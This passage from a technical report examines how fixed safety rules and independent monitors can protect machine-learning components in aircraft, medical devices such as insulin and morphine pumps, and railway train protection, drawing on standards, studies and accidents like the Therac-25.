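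The FAA counts any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. On a strict reading, failures of the cargo aircraft's autopilot and monitor therefore count as a single failure until the designers show that they are independent.

In practice, the Certification Management Team is more lenient about design mistakes, accepting that complete protection may be impractical in complex systems such as electronic flight controls. It says manufacturers should reduce the exposure as far as practical, justify what remains, and describe which errors each monitor covers, but it does not want them to quantify that coverage. This makes sense for conventional design mistakes, whose frequency nobody can estimate well. For a trained classifier, however, engineers could at least partly measure how often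 it makes errors that the rule misses, and the team's approach leaves this out.

### Safety monitoring under DO-178C

DO-178C has a short passage on safety monitoring. It allows developers to lower the monitored software to the level that matches the *loss* of its function, provided that the monitor has three properties:

- The monitor has the level that matches the worst failure of the function it watches.
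- It detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions.
- The failure that causes the hazard cannot also disable the monitor or its protective mechanism.

For the cargo aircraft, a wrong autopilot output can be more serious than losing the autopilot. A commanded dive near the ground could be catastrophic. If the monitor disconnects the autopilot and a pilot takes over, the failure may be only major, and level C is enough. With no pilot on board, disconnecting the autopilot could itself be catastrophic, so the monitor would justify a lower level only if a trustworthy fallback could fly the aircraft.

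If the monitor shares a processor with the autopilot, *partitioning* has to stop the autopilot from overwriting the monitor's memory, corrupting its inputs and outputs, or using its processing time. The partitioning software needs at least the monitor's assurance level, because an error in it could let the autopilot disable the monitor. Separate hardware removes some of these risks, but a fault in a shared power supply or sensor could still affect both systems.

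Level A also does not guarantee a good rule. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If those requirements specify that the monitor acts at 100 feet above the ground when it needs to act at 400, developers can meet all 71 objectives and still deliver a monitor that acts too late.

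### The parts of a run-time assurance system

In 2021 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269-21, a general practice for keeping complex aircraft functions within safe limits. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) had already examined the same idea for NASA. The ASTM practice surrounds the complex function with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Its appendices apply this design to ground collision avoidance and to an autopilot that uses machine learning.

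The *input manager* checks the data that the monitor and recovery function depend on. For ground collision avoidance, this includes the terrain map and the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. The manager might reject a position that is too old or that jumps by a mile between readings. Bad data can make a correctly programmed rule dangerous, as happened in 2008 when an Airbus A330's flight computers acted on false readings and pitched the aircraft down. The learned autopilot may use other data, such as camera images, that the manager does not check.

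Fenn and colleagues warn that if the autopilot's own software cleans up the data for both itself and the monitor, the monitor relies on work done inside the less trusted function. The developers would then have to raise that function, or at least the shared processing, to the monitor's assurance level.

The *safety monitor* checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a limit. A monitor for a learned autopilot could compare a projected recovery path with the terrain, as Auto GCAS does on the F-16, and also check bank, pitch and airspeed against limits.

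The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to work. Consider an aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 100 metres per second, which loses 50 metres of height every second. If the pull-up accelerates the aircraft at 2*g* at right angles to its path, the path curves with a radius of

*r* = *v*² / *a* = 100² / 19.6 ≈ 510 metres

The aircraft loses another 510 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 68 metres, before it levels off. If detecting the danger and starting the recovery take one second, the monitor has to act at least 118 metres above level ground. It needs an extra margin for errors in the map or the measured position, and still more if the ground is rising.

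The *switch* determines which system's commands reach the controls. It has to be as trustworthy as the monitor, because a correct warning is useless if the switch sticks. Designers must also decide when to return control to the autopilot. If the switch did so as soon as the aircraft was level, an autopilot that still had the same wrong input could dive again. A sensible rule might be to wait until the aircraft has climbed well clear and the autopilot's commands have stayed within limits for some time.

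The *recovery function*'s task is much easier than the autopilot's. It need only keep the aircraft safe, perhaps by rolling the wings level and climbing, and then hold a steady course until another system or a person can take over. But climbing is unsafe if another aircraft is above, so some systems need several recovery functions and a fixed order of priority. Choosing among them can become a hard problem. Fenn and colleagues warn that if the choice requires a learned function, assuring the protection may be as difficult as assuring the system it protects.

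### Hybrid ACAS Xu: keeping the table where the network is unproved

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its horizontal logic was originally a lookup table. For each combination of distance, direction, headings, speeds, time to loss of vertical separation and previous advice, the table scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers found that a set of small neural networks could approximate the table in about 3 megabytes.

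A network that agrees with the table almost everywhere might still turn the aircraft towards an intruder in a few situations. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues propose using the networks only where engineers can verify them. They divide the possible inputs into small boxes. Before flight, a verification tool tries to prove for each box that the network gives only advice that the table would also give in that box. The aircraft uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeds and keeps the table for the rest.

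In flight, a simple check finds the box that contains the current situation and selects the network or the table. Engineers settled before take-off whether turns are safe throughout that box, so the check does not need to assess them. This is a stronger safeguard than a rule that flags suspicious outputs, which could miss a plausible but wrong turn. If the proof failed for a box, the system uses the table there, even if the network is correct.

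The method works because the table precisely defines acceptable behaviour, a definition most classifiers lack. Agreement with the table cannot correct a poor decision in the table or a false position for the other aircraft. If a sensor places an intruder 500 metres to the left of its true position, the outputs of both the network and the table will be based on the wrong position.

Switching between them also needs care. Two neighbouring boxes might allow different turns, each acceptable alone, but an aircraft that alternated between left and right could barely turn at all. More generally, Fenn and colleagues say that switching behaviour may itself need a safety requirement. The saving in memory depends on how many boxes the tool can prove.

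### A learned runway system at level A

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE have spent a long time jointly writing an aviation standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, which they had aimed to publish in June 2026. The standard treats the trained model and its associated data processing as a unit with its own development process. Regulators would also have to accept the standard before manufacturers could use it as a recognised route to certification.

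*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines how one might argue for the safety of a learned function at level A. The FAA published the study, by engineers at GE companies, in July 2026, but it is research and not FAA policy. The hypothetical system uses camera images to steer the aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown.

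Cameras on the nose and both wings each send images to a separate unit. In each unit, a filter blocks images unlike the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management system combines the three units' estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Losing the estimates or receiving misleading ones could be catastrophic.

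Paul and colleagues organise their argument around three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means that the system follows the specification in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect.

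Innocuity is the hardest of these to show for a neural network, because engineers usually cannot trace each part of the network to a requirement. In the study, they instead list the ways the network could contribute to harm and find a requirement that addresses each one. Some of those requirements apply to other components. For example, the unit cannot detect when the network gives a wrong answer for an ordinary image, so the flight management system has to catch the error. The argument depends on the list being complete, which the engineers acknowledge is hard to prove for a real-world system.

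The flight management system announces a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If each cycle took a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 100 knots would travel about 51 metres before the announcement. If two units agreed on the same wrong position, the system would not announce a failure.

The study's test results give some reason to worry that the three units could make the same mistake. The study uses a model that other researchers trained on about 179,000 simulated images of morning, afternoon, night and cloudy conditions. The model's squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. If all three units used this model, they would all be less accurate during a night landing. The images came from one simulated wing camera, so the results can't be used to estimate how often three units would make the same mistake.

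The announcement turns misleading information into missing information but does not restore control, and the study's hazard assessment classes both as catastrophic. A pilot might take over in one of the study's two scenarios, but the other has no human. For that case, the design would need an assured recovery function, such as steering by another sensor. Paul and colleagues call their use of three units a simple illustration, and they list reliable detection of the model's failures in operation among the open questions.

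### Whether anyone can write a monitor for perception

A fixed rule is well suited to preventing ground collisions because a map and a predicted path provide most of the information it needs. There is no equivalent map for a system that detects people on a runway. To catch every person the system misses, a monitor would have to locate people itself, which is the same task the system performs.

According to Fenn and colleagues, this objection affects the assurance levels because a learned function can drop to level C behind a level A monitor only if the monitor detects all of the function's dangerous failures in all operating conditions. They think engineers may be able to stop the function from disabling the monitor, but they are unsure whether complete detection is feasible or whether a learned function can reach level C. Many monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs are also learned, and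 the model can still mishandle an input that looks familiar.

A run-time monitor can check the operating conditions instead of the scene. If a camera system is unreliable in dim light or fog, a separate sensor can measure light or visibility and switch the system off when either is too low. Researchers have tested monitors of this general kind in flight. The approach is useful when engineers know what makes the model fail, but it won't help when a person's clothing matches the runway on a clear afternoon.

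Other researchers criticise the use of a separate sensor. Fenn and colleagues discuss a 2020 proposal by Jha and colleagues, who argue that a system's main perception will surely be better than any separate perception its monitor could have. They propose that the monitor build a model of the surroundings from the main system's inputs. This could give the monitor a much richer picture, but it would then share the main system's sensors, and so some of their errors.

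Software can also correct a learned output without detecting whether it is wrong. Schuster and colleagues developed a method for cars in which software enlarges the box that a neural network draws around each detected object. A proof establishes how much larger the boxes must be to contain the whole object, given how well they matched the objects in training. This makes a badly placed box safer, but it does not help when the network misses a pedestrian altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

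A similar idea is to replace uncertain estimates with worst-case values. If a model's estimate of how slippery the runway is has high uncertainty, the system can assume that the runway is very slippery. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate, and the system then won't replace it. Some versions also relax the safety margin when the situation appears less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that the system then needs reliable perception to decide when it can tolerate unreliable perception, and they consider such designs unlikely to be acceptable for aviation's more critical functions.

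The certificates that Jackson and colleagues proposed for cars avoid part of the problem, because the monitor checks only the evidence that the main system supplies. Runway alignment may allow an even simpler check that uses precise satellite positioning to measure the aircraft's distance from a surveyed centreline, although this would not detect someone who has just walked onto the runway.

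## Medical devices: risk controls outside the software

Manufacturers of medical devices, like aircraft designers, may develop a component less rigorously if something outside it prevents the harm it could cause. Device manufacturers have more freedom than aircraft designers in choosing that safeguard, which can be a mechanical stop, a second computer or even a procedure that nurses follow.

### The order of risk controls

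The international standard ISO 14971 covers how manufacturers manage the risks of their devices. When a risk is unacceptable, they have to consider three kinds of control in order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or makes it less severe.
2. Protective measures in the device or in the way it is made.
3. Information for safety, such as warnings, and training where appropriate.

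A morphine pump with a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose would be safe by design, though nurses would have to refill it often. An hourly limit of 6 milligrams is a protective measure. An instruction in the manual to give frail patients lower doses is information for safety.

An override rule is normally a protective measure. The trained model that recommends doses is part of the treatment and a source of risk, so it is not a risk control. If the manufacturer also relied on the model to sound an alarm when a patient's breathing looked dangerous, that alarm would count as a protective measure, since guidance on the standard groups alarms with automatic cut-offs. This grouping overrates alarms, because an alarm protects the patient only if a nurse hears it and comes, whereas a cut-off stops the flow by itself.

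Manufacturers must verify that each control is in place and works. They must also check whether the control creates new risks. For example, the hourly limit can leave an opioid-tolerant patient in pain.

### How an outside control lowers the software's class

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing medical device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission's 2015 amendment, *Medical device software*, gives the current definitions of the standard's three safety classes, which depend on the risk that remains after the manufacturer accounts for controls outside the software. The Johner Institute, which advises device manufacturers, lists what developers have to document for each class.

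| Class | Risk that remains after outside controls | Main documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or an acceptable risk | Requirements, system tests, release |
| B | Unacceptable, with a possible injury that is not serious | Also architecture and more verification |
| C | Unacceptable, with possible death or serious injury | Also detailed design |

The Johner Institute calls these definitions problematic, because manufacturers generally may not sell a device with an unacceptable risk. The wording makes more sense as a thought experiment. To choose the class, manufacturers assume that the software fails and ignore any controls inside it.

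Suppose the pump's trained model runs as its own software system and releases doses without a nurse. It starts in class C because it could give a fatal overdose. The manufacturer then adds the hourly limit, on a separate processor that measures the flow itself. Most patients would now survive the largest dose the model could give, but suppose that one in 200 is so frail that a dose under the limit would stop their breathing. The manufacturer has to assume that the model fails, so the risk of death is still one in 200 and the model stays in class C.

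Next the manufacturer adds a breathing sensor with a fixed cut-off. The cut-off fails to stop the flow in one of every 1,000 such emergencies, so the risk of death falls to one in 200,000. If, under its policy, the manufacturer accepts a risk of death below one in 100,000, the overdose no longer determines the model's class. The model could still withhold doses and leave patients in pain. If the manufacturer considers that risk unacceptable but the injury not serious, the model moves to class B. The software that runs the cut-off stays in class C, because nothing else would protect a frail patient from an overdose.

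The one-in-1,000 figure has to be true of the frail patients in these emergencies, not just of patients in general. If their breathing is so shallow that the sensor misses the problem in one of every 100 cases, the risk rises to one in 20,000 and the model goes back to class C.

Moving from class C to class B doesn't save much work. The Johner Institute thinks many arguments over the two classes are of little use and recommends that manufacturers develop all their software to class C. Even this small saving may soon disappear, because the next edition would replace the three classes with two levels, one for the present class A and one for B and C together, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) still described this edition as a draft in October. Under the draft, the pump's model would get the lower level only if the manufacturer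 also dealt with the risk of untreated pain.

A human check can also serve as the outside control. IEC lists health care procedures alongside hardware and independent software, so having a nurse check each dose could lower the software's safety class. The Johner Institute notes that manufacturers usually need usability tests to show that such a check works. Those tests should include wrong recommendations from the software, because radiologists often accepted wrong grades in the mammography experiment.

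### Keeping the rule separate inside one device

Many devices run all their software on one processor. The Johner Institute writes that a component that monitors another within the same software system can reduce the risk but cannot lower the safety class. The amendment's wording seems a little more permissive for individual parts, because manufacturers may apply the same test to each *software item* (any identifiable part of a program) and count controls outside that item. The pump's model could then have a lower class than the hourly limit, while the software as a whole kept the higher class.

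To justify different classes, the manufacturer has to show *segregation*, meaning that a fault in one item cannot spread to another. The clearest way is to run the items on separate processors that share no resources. On a shared processor, the manufacturer would need partitioning like that in aircraft, and would also have to show that the model cannot send commands to the motor by another route. As in aircraft, a faulty shared sensor could still give both items wrong data.

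Some devices avoid the problem by keeping the safeguard out of software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) mentions heart pacemakers and defibrillators in which a purely hardware "safety core" backs up a more complex primary system.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died as a result. The machine used ordinary programmed software rather than a learned classifier, but the accidents are the best-known example of what can happen when a manufacturer removes independent safeguards and relies on software alone.

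Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents in their 1993 paper, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had built earlier machines with hardware interlocks (circuits and mechanical devices that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration). It left some of these off the Therac-25 because the software was supposed to do the same job. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors.

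The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not fully register the correction. The machine fired the strong beam without the target in place, and the patient received roughly 100 times the intended dose.

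The console reported that the patient had received too little radiation. The beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, which made them read low. The intensity that made the beam dangerous also made the measurement fail, so a rule that stopped treatment at a maximum measured dose could have failed too.

A hospital physicist, Frank Borger, later found the same programming error in the older Therac-20. There it had blown fuses but injured nobody, because the hardware interlocks stopped the beam. Such direct comparisons of the same software fault with and without an independent safeguard are rare. The interlocks had also hidden the fault, since users replaced the fuses and carried on. An override rule can hide a trained model's errors in the same way unless someone records and investigates the rule's interventions.

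After the accidents, the manufacturer added hardware protection, including an independent circuit to shut off the beam and a sensor for the turntable's position. These work well because beam strength and turntable position are easy to measure directly, unlike a patient's tolerance for morphine.

### Requirements for closed-loop devices

A device that measures a patient and adjusts the treatment by itself is a *physiologic closed-loop controller*. The standard for developing these controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, requires manufacturers to describe how patients respond to the treatment, how much that response varies and what might disturb it. It also requires a fallback mode for when the device detects a fault. Any numerical limits on the dose come from the manufacturer's risk analysis.

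The FDA has more specific requirements for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump to deliver them. It set them out in an order for Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019 and published them in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Several of these *special controls* affect the fixed safeguards:

- The controller may take glucose readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this kind of use, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
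- It must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- The manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails and when it returns.
- The manufacturer must trace every hazard to adequate controls and validate all of those controls in the final design.
- The controller must keep a record of its commands, malfunctions and alarms.

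The FDA also requires clinical data and a study of whether people can use the device safely. The special controls don't set a maximum insulin dose or require an independent safety monitor. A manufacturer could meet the controls with a separate rule, or by other means if the FDA found the evidence adequate.

The FDA recognises an override rule as a separate product. Its *Product Classification* has an entry for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin at specified thresholds. In February 2026 the agency cleared a Medtronic program that does this (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). The program stops insulin for between 30 minutes and two hours when glucose is low or the program predicts that it soon will be.

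The time limit is there because stopping an insulin pump is safe only for a while. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. Too much insulin can lower their blood glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours. But going without insulin for many hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

### What the insulin algorithm decides, and what limits it

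In a typical automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to adjust a steady background flow of insulin called the *basal* rate. The algorithm may also give a larger dose, a *bolus*, to correct high glucose. Most systems are *hybrid*, meaning users still announce their meals. A fully closed loop would handle meals without these announcements.

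Control-IQ uses a programmed model, not a trained one, to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. The original version reduces insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and stops the basal flow if it is below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can give a correction of 60% of the calculated dose, at most once an hour and never more than 6 units.

A trained model could take over the calculation while the manufacturer kept these limits. Designers of artificial pancreases have long proposed this kind of separation, with one module to recommend insulin and another to prevent low glucose. Whether the limits protect the patient from a bad sensor reading depends on the source of their data.

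| Fixed rule | Depends on the glucose value? | Effect if the sensor reads far too high |
|---|---|---|
| Stop insulin when glucose is or will soon be low | Yes | Does not act |
| Cap each automatic correction | No | Blocks only very large doses |
| Allow one correction an hour | No | Slows a series of wrong doses |
| Fall back when readings stop | No | Does not act while readings still arrive |

Missing readings are fairly easy to handle. Innolitics, which reproduces FDA clearance documents, reports that after 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 pump delivers insulin at no more than the preprogrammed basal rate until a valid reading arrives. That rate can still be too high for someone whose glucose is already falling, but the algorithm can no longer add to it.

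A plausible but wrong reading is more dangerous. Suppose a person's true glucose is 65 mg/dL and the sensor reads a steady 200. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the algorithm aims for 110. The full correction would be (200 − 110) ÷ 40, or 2.25 units. A dose of 60% of that, 1.35 units, is far below the 6-unit cap but enough to lower glucose by about 54 mg/dL, which could be fatal for someone starting at 65. The rule that stops insulin does not help, because it uses the same false reading as the algorithm.

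This can happen for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Hydroxyurea, a drug prescribed for sickle-cell disease and some cancers, makes certain glucose sensors read too high. Tandem tells people who take it not to use Control-IQ with those sensors. This warning is information for safety, the lowest-priority type of risk control in ISO 14971, and it protects people from an error that affects both the algorithm and the suspend rule.

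Errors in the other direction usually do less harm. If someone sleeps on the sensor, the pressure can make it read low, and the rule then stops insulin needlessly. The person may wake with high glucose, but a limit on the length of the suspension prevents a much more serious problem.

The FDA's main defence against false readings is to require accurate sensors. Among other things, the manufacturer's accuracy study must contain no case in which the sensor read above 180 mg/dL while the true value was below 70. Suppose a study compared 10,000 readings with blood tests and found no such case. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about three in 10,000. With 288 readings a day, that rate would produce one such error about every 12 days. The true rate may be far lower, but a study of this size can't establish that. Readings from the same person are also not independent, which weakens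 the evidence further.

### Trials of neural-network controllers

In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues published a clinical trial of an artificial pancreas that used an extensively trained neural network to deliver insulin. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) called it the first such trial. They had trained the network to imitate a control algorithm that the university had already tested, in order to save computing power so that the controller could run on an insulin pump.

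Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used both controllers in random order, in hotel sessions of about 20 hours each. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials, gives the detailed results.

| Measure | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
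| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Time to calculate one dose | 1.4 milliseconds | 8.3 milliseconds |

The researchers also ran both algorithms in the background on identical inputs. Their insulin recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, or about half a unit over an 18-hour session if every difference were in the same direction. No adverse events occurred. However, the trial was too small to establish that the network was no worse than the original, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*.

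The small average difference is reassuring, but it does not show how large the worst difference could be. The network was trained on about 4.5 million simulated days, far more than any trial could cover. But like the ACAS Xu networks, it learned to reproduce the original's decisions, including any mistakes.

The trial also had much stronger safeguards than home use would. Participants stayed in a supervised hotel and had experience with automated insulin delivery. The registry entry describes this supervision but lists no fixed ceilings on the network's doses. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the trial paper called for external safety supervision of neural-network controllers, whose decisions are hard to explain. The results are good evidence that the network copied its teacher closely, but they can't establish how well a fixed limit would catch its errors, which the trial was not designed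 to test.

AIDANET, a later system from the same university, was tested in people's homes. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor and colleagues, 2025) compared a week of AIDANET with a week of usual care in six adults. Participants spent 66.4% of the time in the target range with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. They spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with AIDANET, or about 23 minutes a day, and 0.9% with usual care, or about 13 minutes. With six people, neither difference is strong evidence. There were no serious adverse events, and the researchers monitored safety remotely. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, about 300 times less than the previous version. A retrospective comparison found no differences between the two versions' doses when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, but it used the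 sensor's readings, so it could not show what happened when those readings were wrong.

Rodrigues and colleagues also review a trial by Jacobs and colleagues in which the safety layer was itself a neural network that predicted low glucose and suspended insulin. Both groups used it, so the trial could not measure how much protection it added. A learned safety layer may predict better than a fixed threshold, but engineers can't check it the way they can check a short rule.

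The trial of PEPPER, an adaptive program that recommends meal doses, is more informative about fixed limits because its researchers counted how often the limits applied. Across 14,723 meal doses, safety limits constrained a median of 5% of recommendations per participant, with a middle range of 2% to 14%. This rate doesn't measure the share of dangerous doses that the limits caught. Some of the larger doses they constrained may have been safe, and the count excludes any dangerous doses within the limits. The trial found no significant difference in low glucose between PEPPER and a standard calculator, but it ended early and lost many participants.

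A controller that learns its own dosing strategy is a harder case. In early 2025, the University of Virginia's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* announced a trial in which 16 adults would use AIDANET with and without a feature based on reinforcement learning, which develops a strategy through trial and reward. The researchers planned supervised sessions, followed by home use with remote monitoring. Such a strategy has no original algorithm for engineers to compare it with dose by dose, so independent limits matter more. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, published in January 2026, adds a separate safety controller for this reason, though it trains the model on a patient simulator, which contains only the sensor faults its designers included.

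### Updating a model after approval

Developers usually want to retrain a model as they collect more data. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed manufacturers to get approval in advance for future changes through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the changes developers intend to make, how they will retrain, test and release each version, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, developers can make those changes without a new submission, as long as they follow it.

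Under the guidance, developers should consider how a change to the model would affect the rest of the device, including its hardware and other software. The guidance does not specifically require them to retest the model together with its fixed safeguards or to measure coverage again. The special controls for insulin controllers come closer to requiring this, because the FDA wants every risk control validated in the final design. Retraining arguably creates a new final design, but that does not settle how much joint testing each update needs.

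Testing the model alone can make a pump look safer when it has become more dangerous. Suppose the morphine pump's model makes 200 dangerous errors in 200,000 demands, and the hourly limit blocks 198 of them. After retraining, the model makes only 100 errors in the same number of demands, but the limit blocks 95. The model's error rate has halved, but the number of dangerous doses that reach patients has risen from two to five. This could happen if retraining eliminated many of the large overdoses that the limit already blocked, but introduced a few smaller ones, below the limit, for frail patients.

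A manufacturer could include a test for this in its plan. It would run the old and new models on the same dangerous cases, with all fixed limits active, and reject the update if harmful doses got through more often with the new model. The cases should include many frail patients and false sensor readings, because a test consisting mostly of large overdoses would measure errors that the limits would stop anyway.

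## Railways: train protection above automatic driving

Railways have the clearest separation of the three sectors. One system drives the train, and another, with a much higher integrity level, stops it if it goes too fast or too far. This works well for automatic driving as long as a driver still watches the track. Without a driver, a learned detector has to find people and obstacles, and no fixed rule covers everything it might miss.

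### Vital functions and fail-safe design

Signalling engineers call a function *vital* if its failure could cause an accident, and *non-vital* otherwise. For example, keeping a set of points (the movable rails that direct a train) locked while a train passes over them is vital, while showing passengers the next stop is non-vital.

Vital equipment is traditionally *fail-safe*, meaning that its likely faults lead to a safe state. In a track circuit, for example, a current through the rails holds up a relay. When a train's wheels short-circuit the rails, the relay drops and the signal protecting that stretch turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also makes the relay drop, so these faults stop trains.

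Software has no such natural tendency, because a programming mistake can turn a signal green as easily as red. Three European standards deal with this:

- EN 50126 describes how to manage safety and reliability over a system's whole life.
- EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and the safety case that a manufacturer must present for them.
- EN 50716 covers software. It replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

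EN 50129 defines the four safety integrity levels (SILs) by the tolerable rate of dangerous failures. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level divides that rate by ten, so SIL 4 allows at most one per 100 million hours. As in aviation, the level also determines how carefully developers must work to avoid design mistakes. Functions with lower requirements than SIL 1 have "basic integrity".

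Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska note that train protection and interlockings are SIL 4. An *interlocking* controls points and signals and prevents two trains from getting conflicting routes.

### What the standards contain about AI

The advice against AI is older than modern machine learning. Milburn and Erskine (2019) report that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, classes AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Haxthausen and colleagues describe the railway standards before EN 50716 as expressly forbidding AI above SIL 1. This slightly overstates the restriction, because developers could use a "not recommended" technique if they justified it. The EN 50128 entry also concerned AI that corrects faults during operation, not AI that interprets images.

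EN 50716 discusses AI in an annex, which specialists describe differently. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, a Siemens Mobility project report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, says the standard explicitly recommends against using AI. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) mentions only its abstract description of the challenges. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) finds no guidance on when developers may use AI or how they could certify it. On any of these readings, a manufacturer that wants a trained model to perform a vital function has no recognised procedure to follow.

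Milburn and Erskine attribute the difficulty to the fact that the standards were developed for mostly deterministic systems, whose outputs people can predict from their inputs. But a trained network is usually deterministic too, since it gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. The lack of a precise specification is the harder problem, as it is with other learned classifiers. The simplest solution is to keep trained models out of vital functions, which European train protection makes possible for driving.

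### How ETCS supervises automatic driving

The European Train Control System (ETCS) stops a train that is about to pass the point it has permission to reach, or that exceeds its speed limit. Railways can add automatic driving software that accelerates and brakes to keep to the timetable. At *grade of automation* 2 (GoA 2), this software drives most of the time, but a driver stays in the cab and remains responsible for safety. In the version of ETCS that uses radio, supervision works as follows:

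1. The interlocking locks the points along a route and checks that no other train occupies it.
2. A trackside computer sends the train a *movement authority*, which is permission to travel as far as a particular point. The message includes the speed limits and gradients along the way.
3. The ETCS computer on the train estimates its position from wheel rotation and other sensors, and corrects the estimate when the train passes transponders between the rails.
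4. The computer calculates a *braking curve*, the highest speed at each position from which the train can still stop in time.
5. The driving software chooses how much to accelerate or brake. ETCS compares the train's actual speed with the curve and applies the brakes if the train is about to cross it.

The driving software cannot cancel this braking. ETCS also doesn't need to understand the software's commands, because it measures their effect on the train.

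The braking curve uses the same reasoning as the rule for the car and the wall. If *a* is the deceleration that the brakes can be relied on to provide, a train travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) and decelerating at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,410 metres to stop. If the brakes take three seconds to work, the train travels another 133 metres. ETCS must also allow for errors in the train's measured position. The specification permits an error of 5 metres plus 5% of the distance since the last transponder, which is 55 metres after a kilometre. The computer therefore has to intervene about 1,600 metres before the end of the movement authority.

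If a fault makes the driving software apply full power as the train approaches that point, ETCS cuts the power and brakes, and the train stops in time. The same would happen if the software were a trained model, so the model can have basic integrity beneath a SIL 4 supervisor, provided it cannot interfere with ETCS or the brakes.

Train protection is close to an ideal case for the separation argument because the danger is exceeding a known speed or passing a known point, and a short calculation covers both. The calculation can still be wrong if someone enters the wrong braking data or the rails are unusually slippery, but neither problem depends on how the driving software works.

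### The Elektra safety bag

ETCS limits what the train does, whereas the older Elektra interlocking checks individual commands. Alcatel Austria developed Elektra for the Austrian Federal Railways, and it entered service in 1989.

Elektra has two software channels. The first works out how to set the points and signals for a requested route. The second, the *safety bag*, checks each resulting command against the railway's safety rules. It might refuse to turn a signal green because a set of points is unlocked or another train has a conflicting route. A command takes effect only if both channels agree. Separate teams wrote the two channels in different programming languages and from different specifications.

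The safety bag was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, which was considered AI in the 1980s. It is still an override rule in the ordinary sense, because people wrote and could review every rule. EN 50128 later listed the safety bag as a recommended technique, even though it discouraged AI.

Elektra's rules can be nearly complete because an interlocking deals with a limited number of points, signals and track sections, each with a few possible states. The rules still depend on accurate data about those states. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so a track circuit shows an occupied section as free. If both channels received that false reading, the first could issue a command for a green signal and the second, the safety bag, could let it through.

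### Where train protection stops helping

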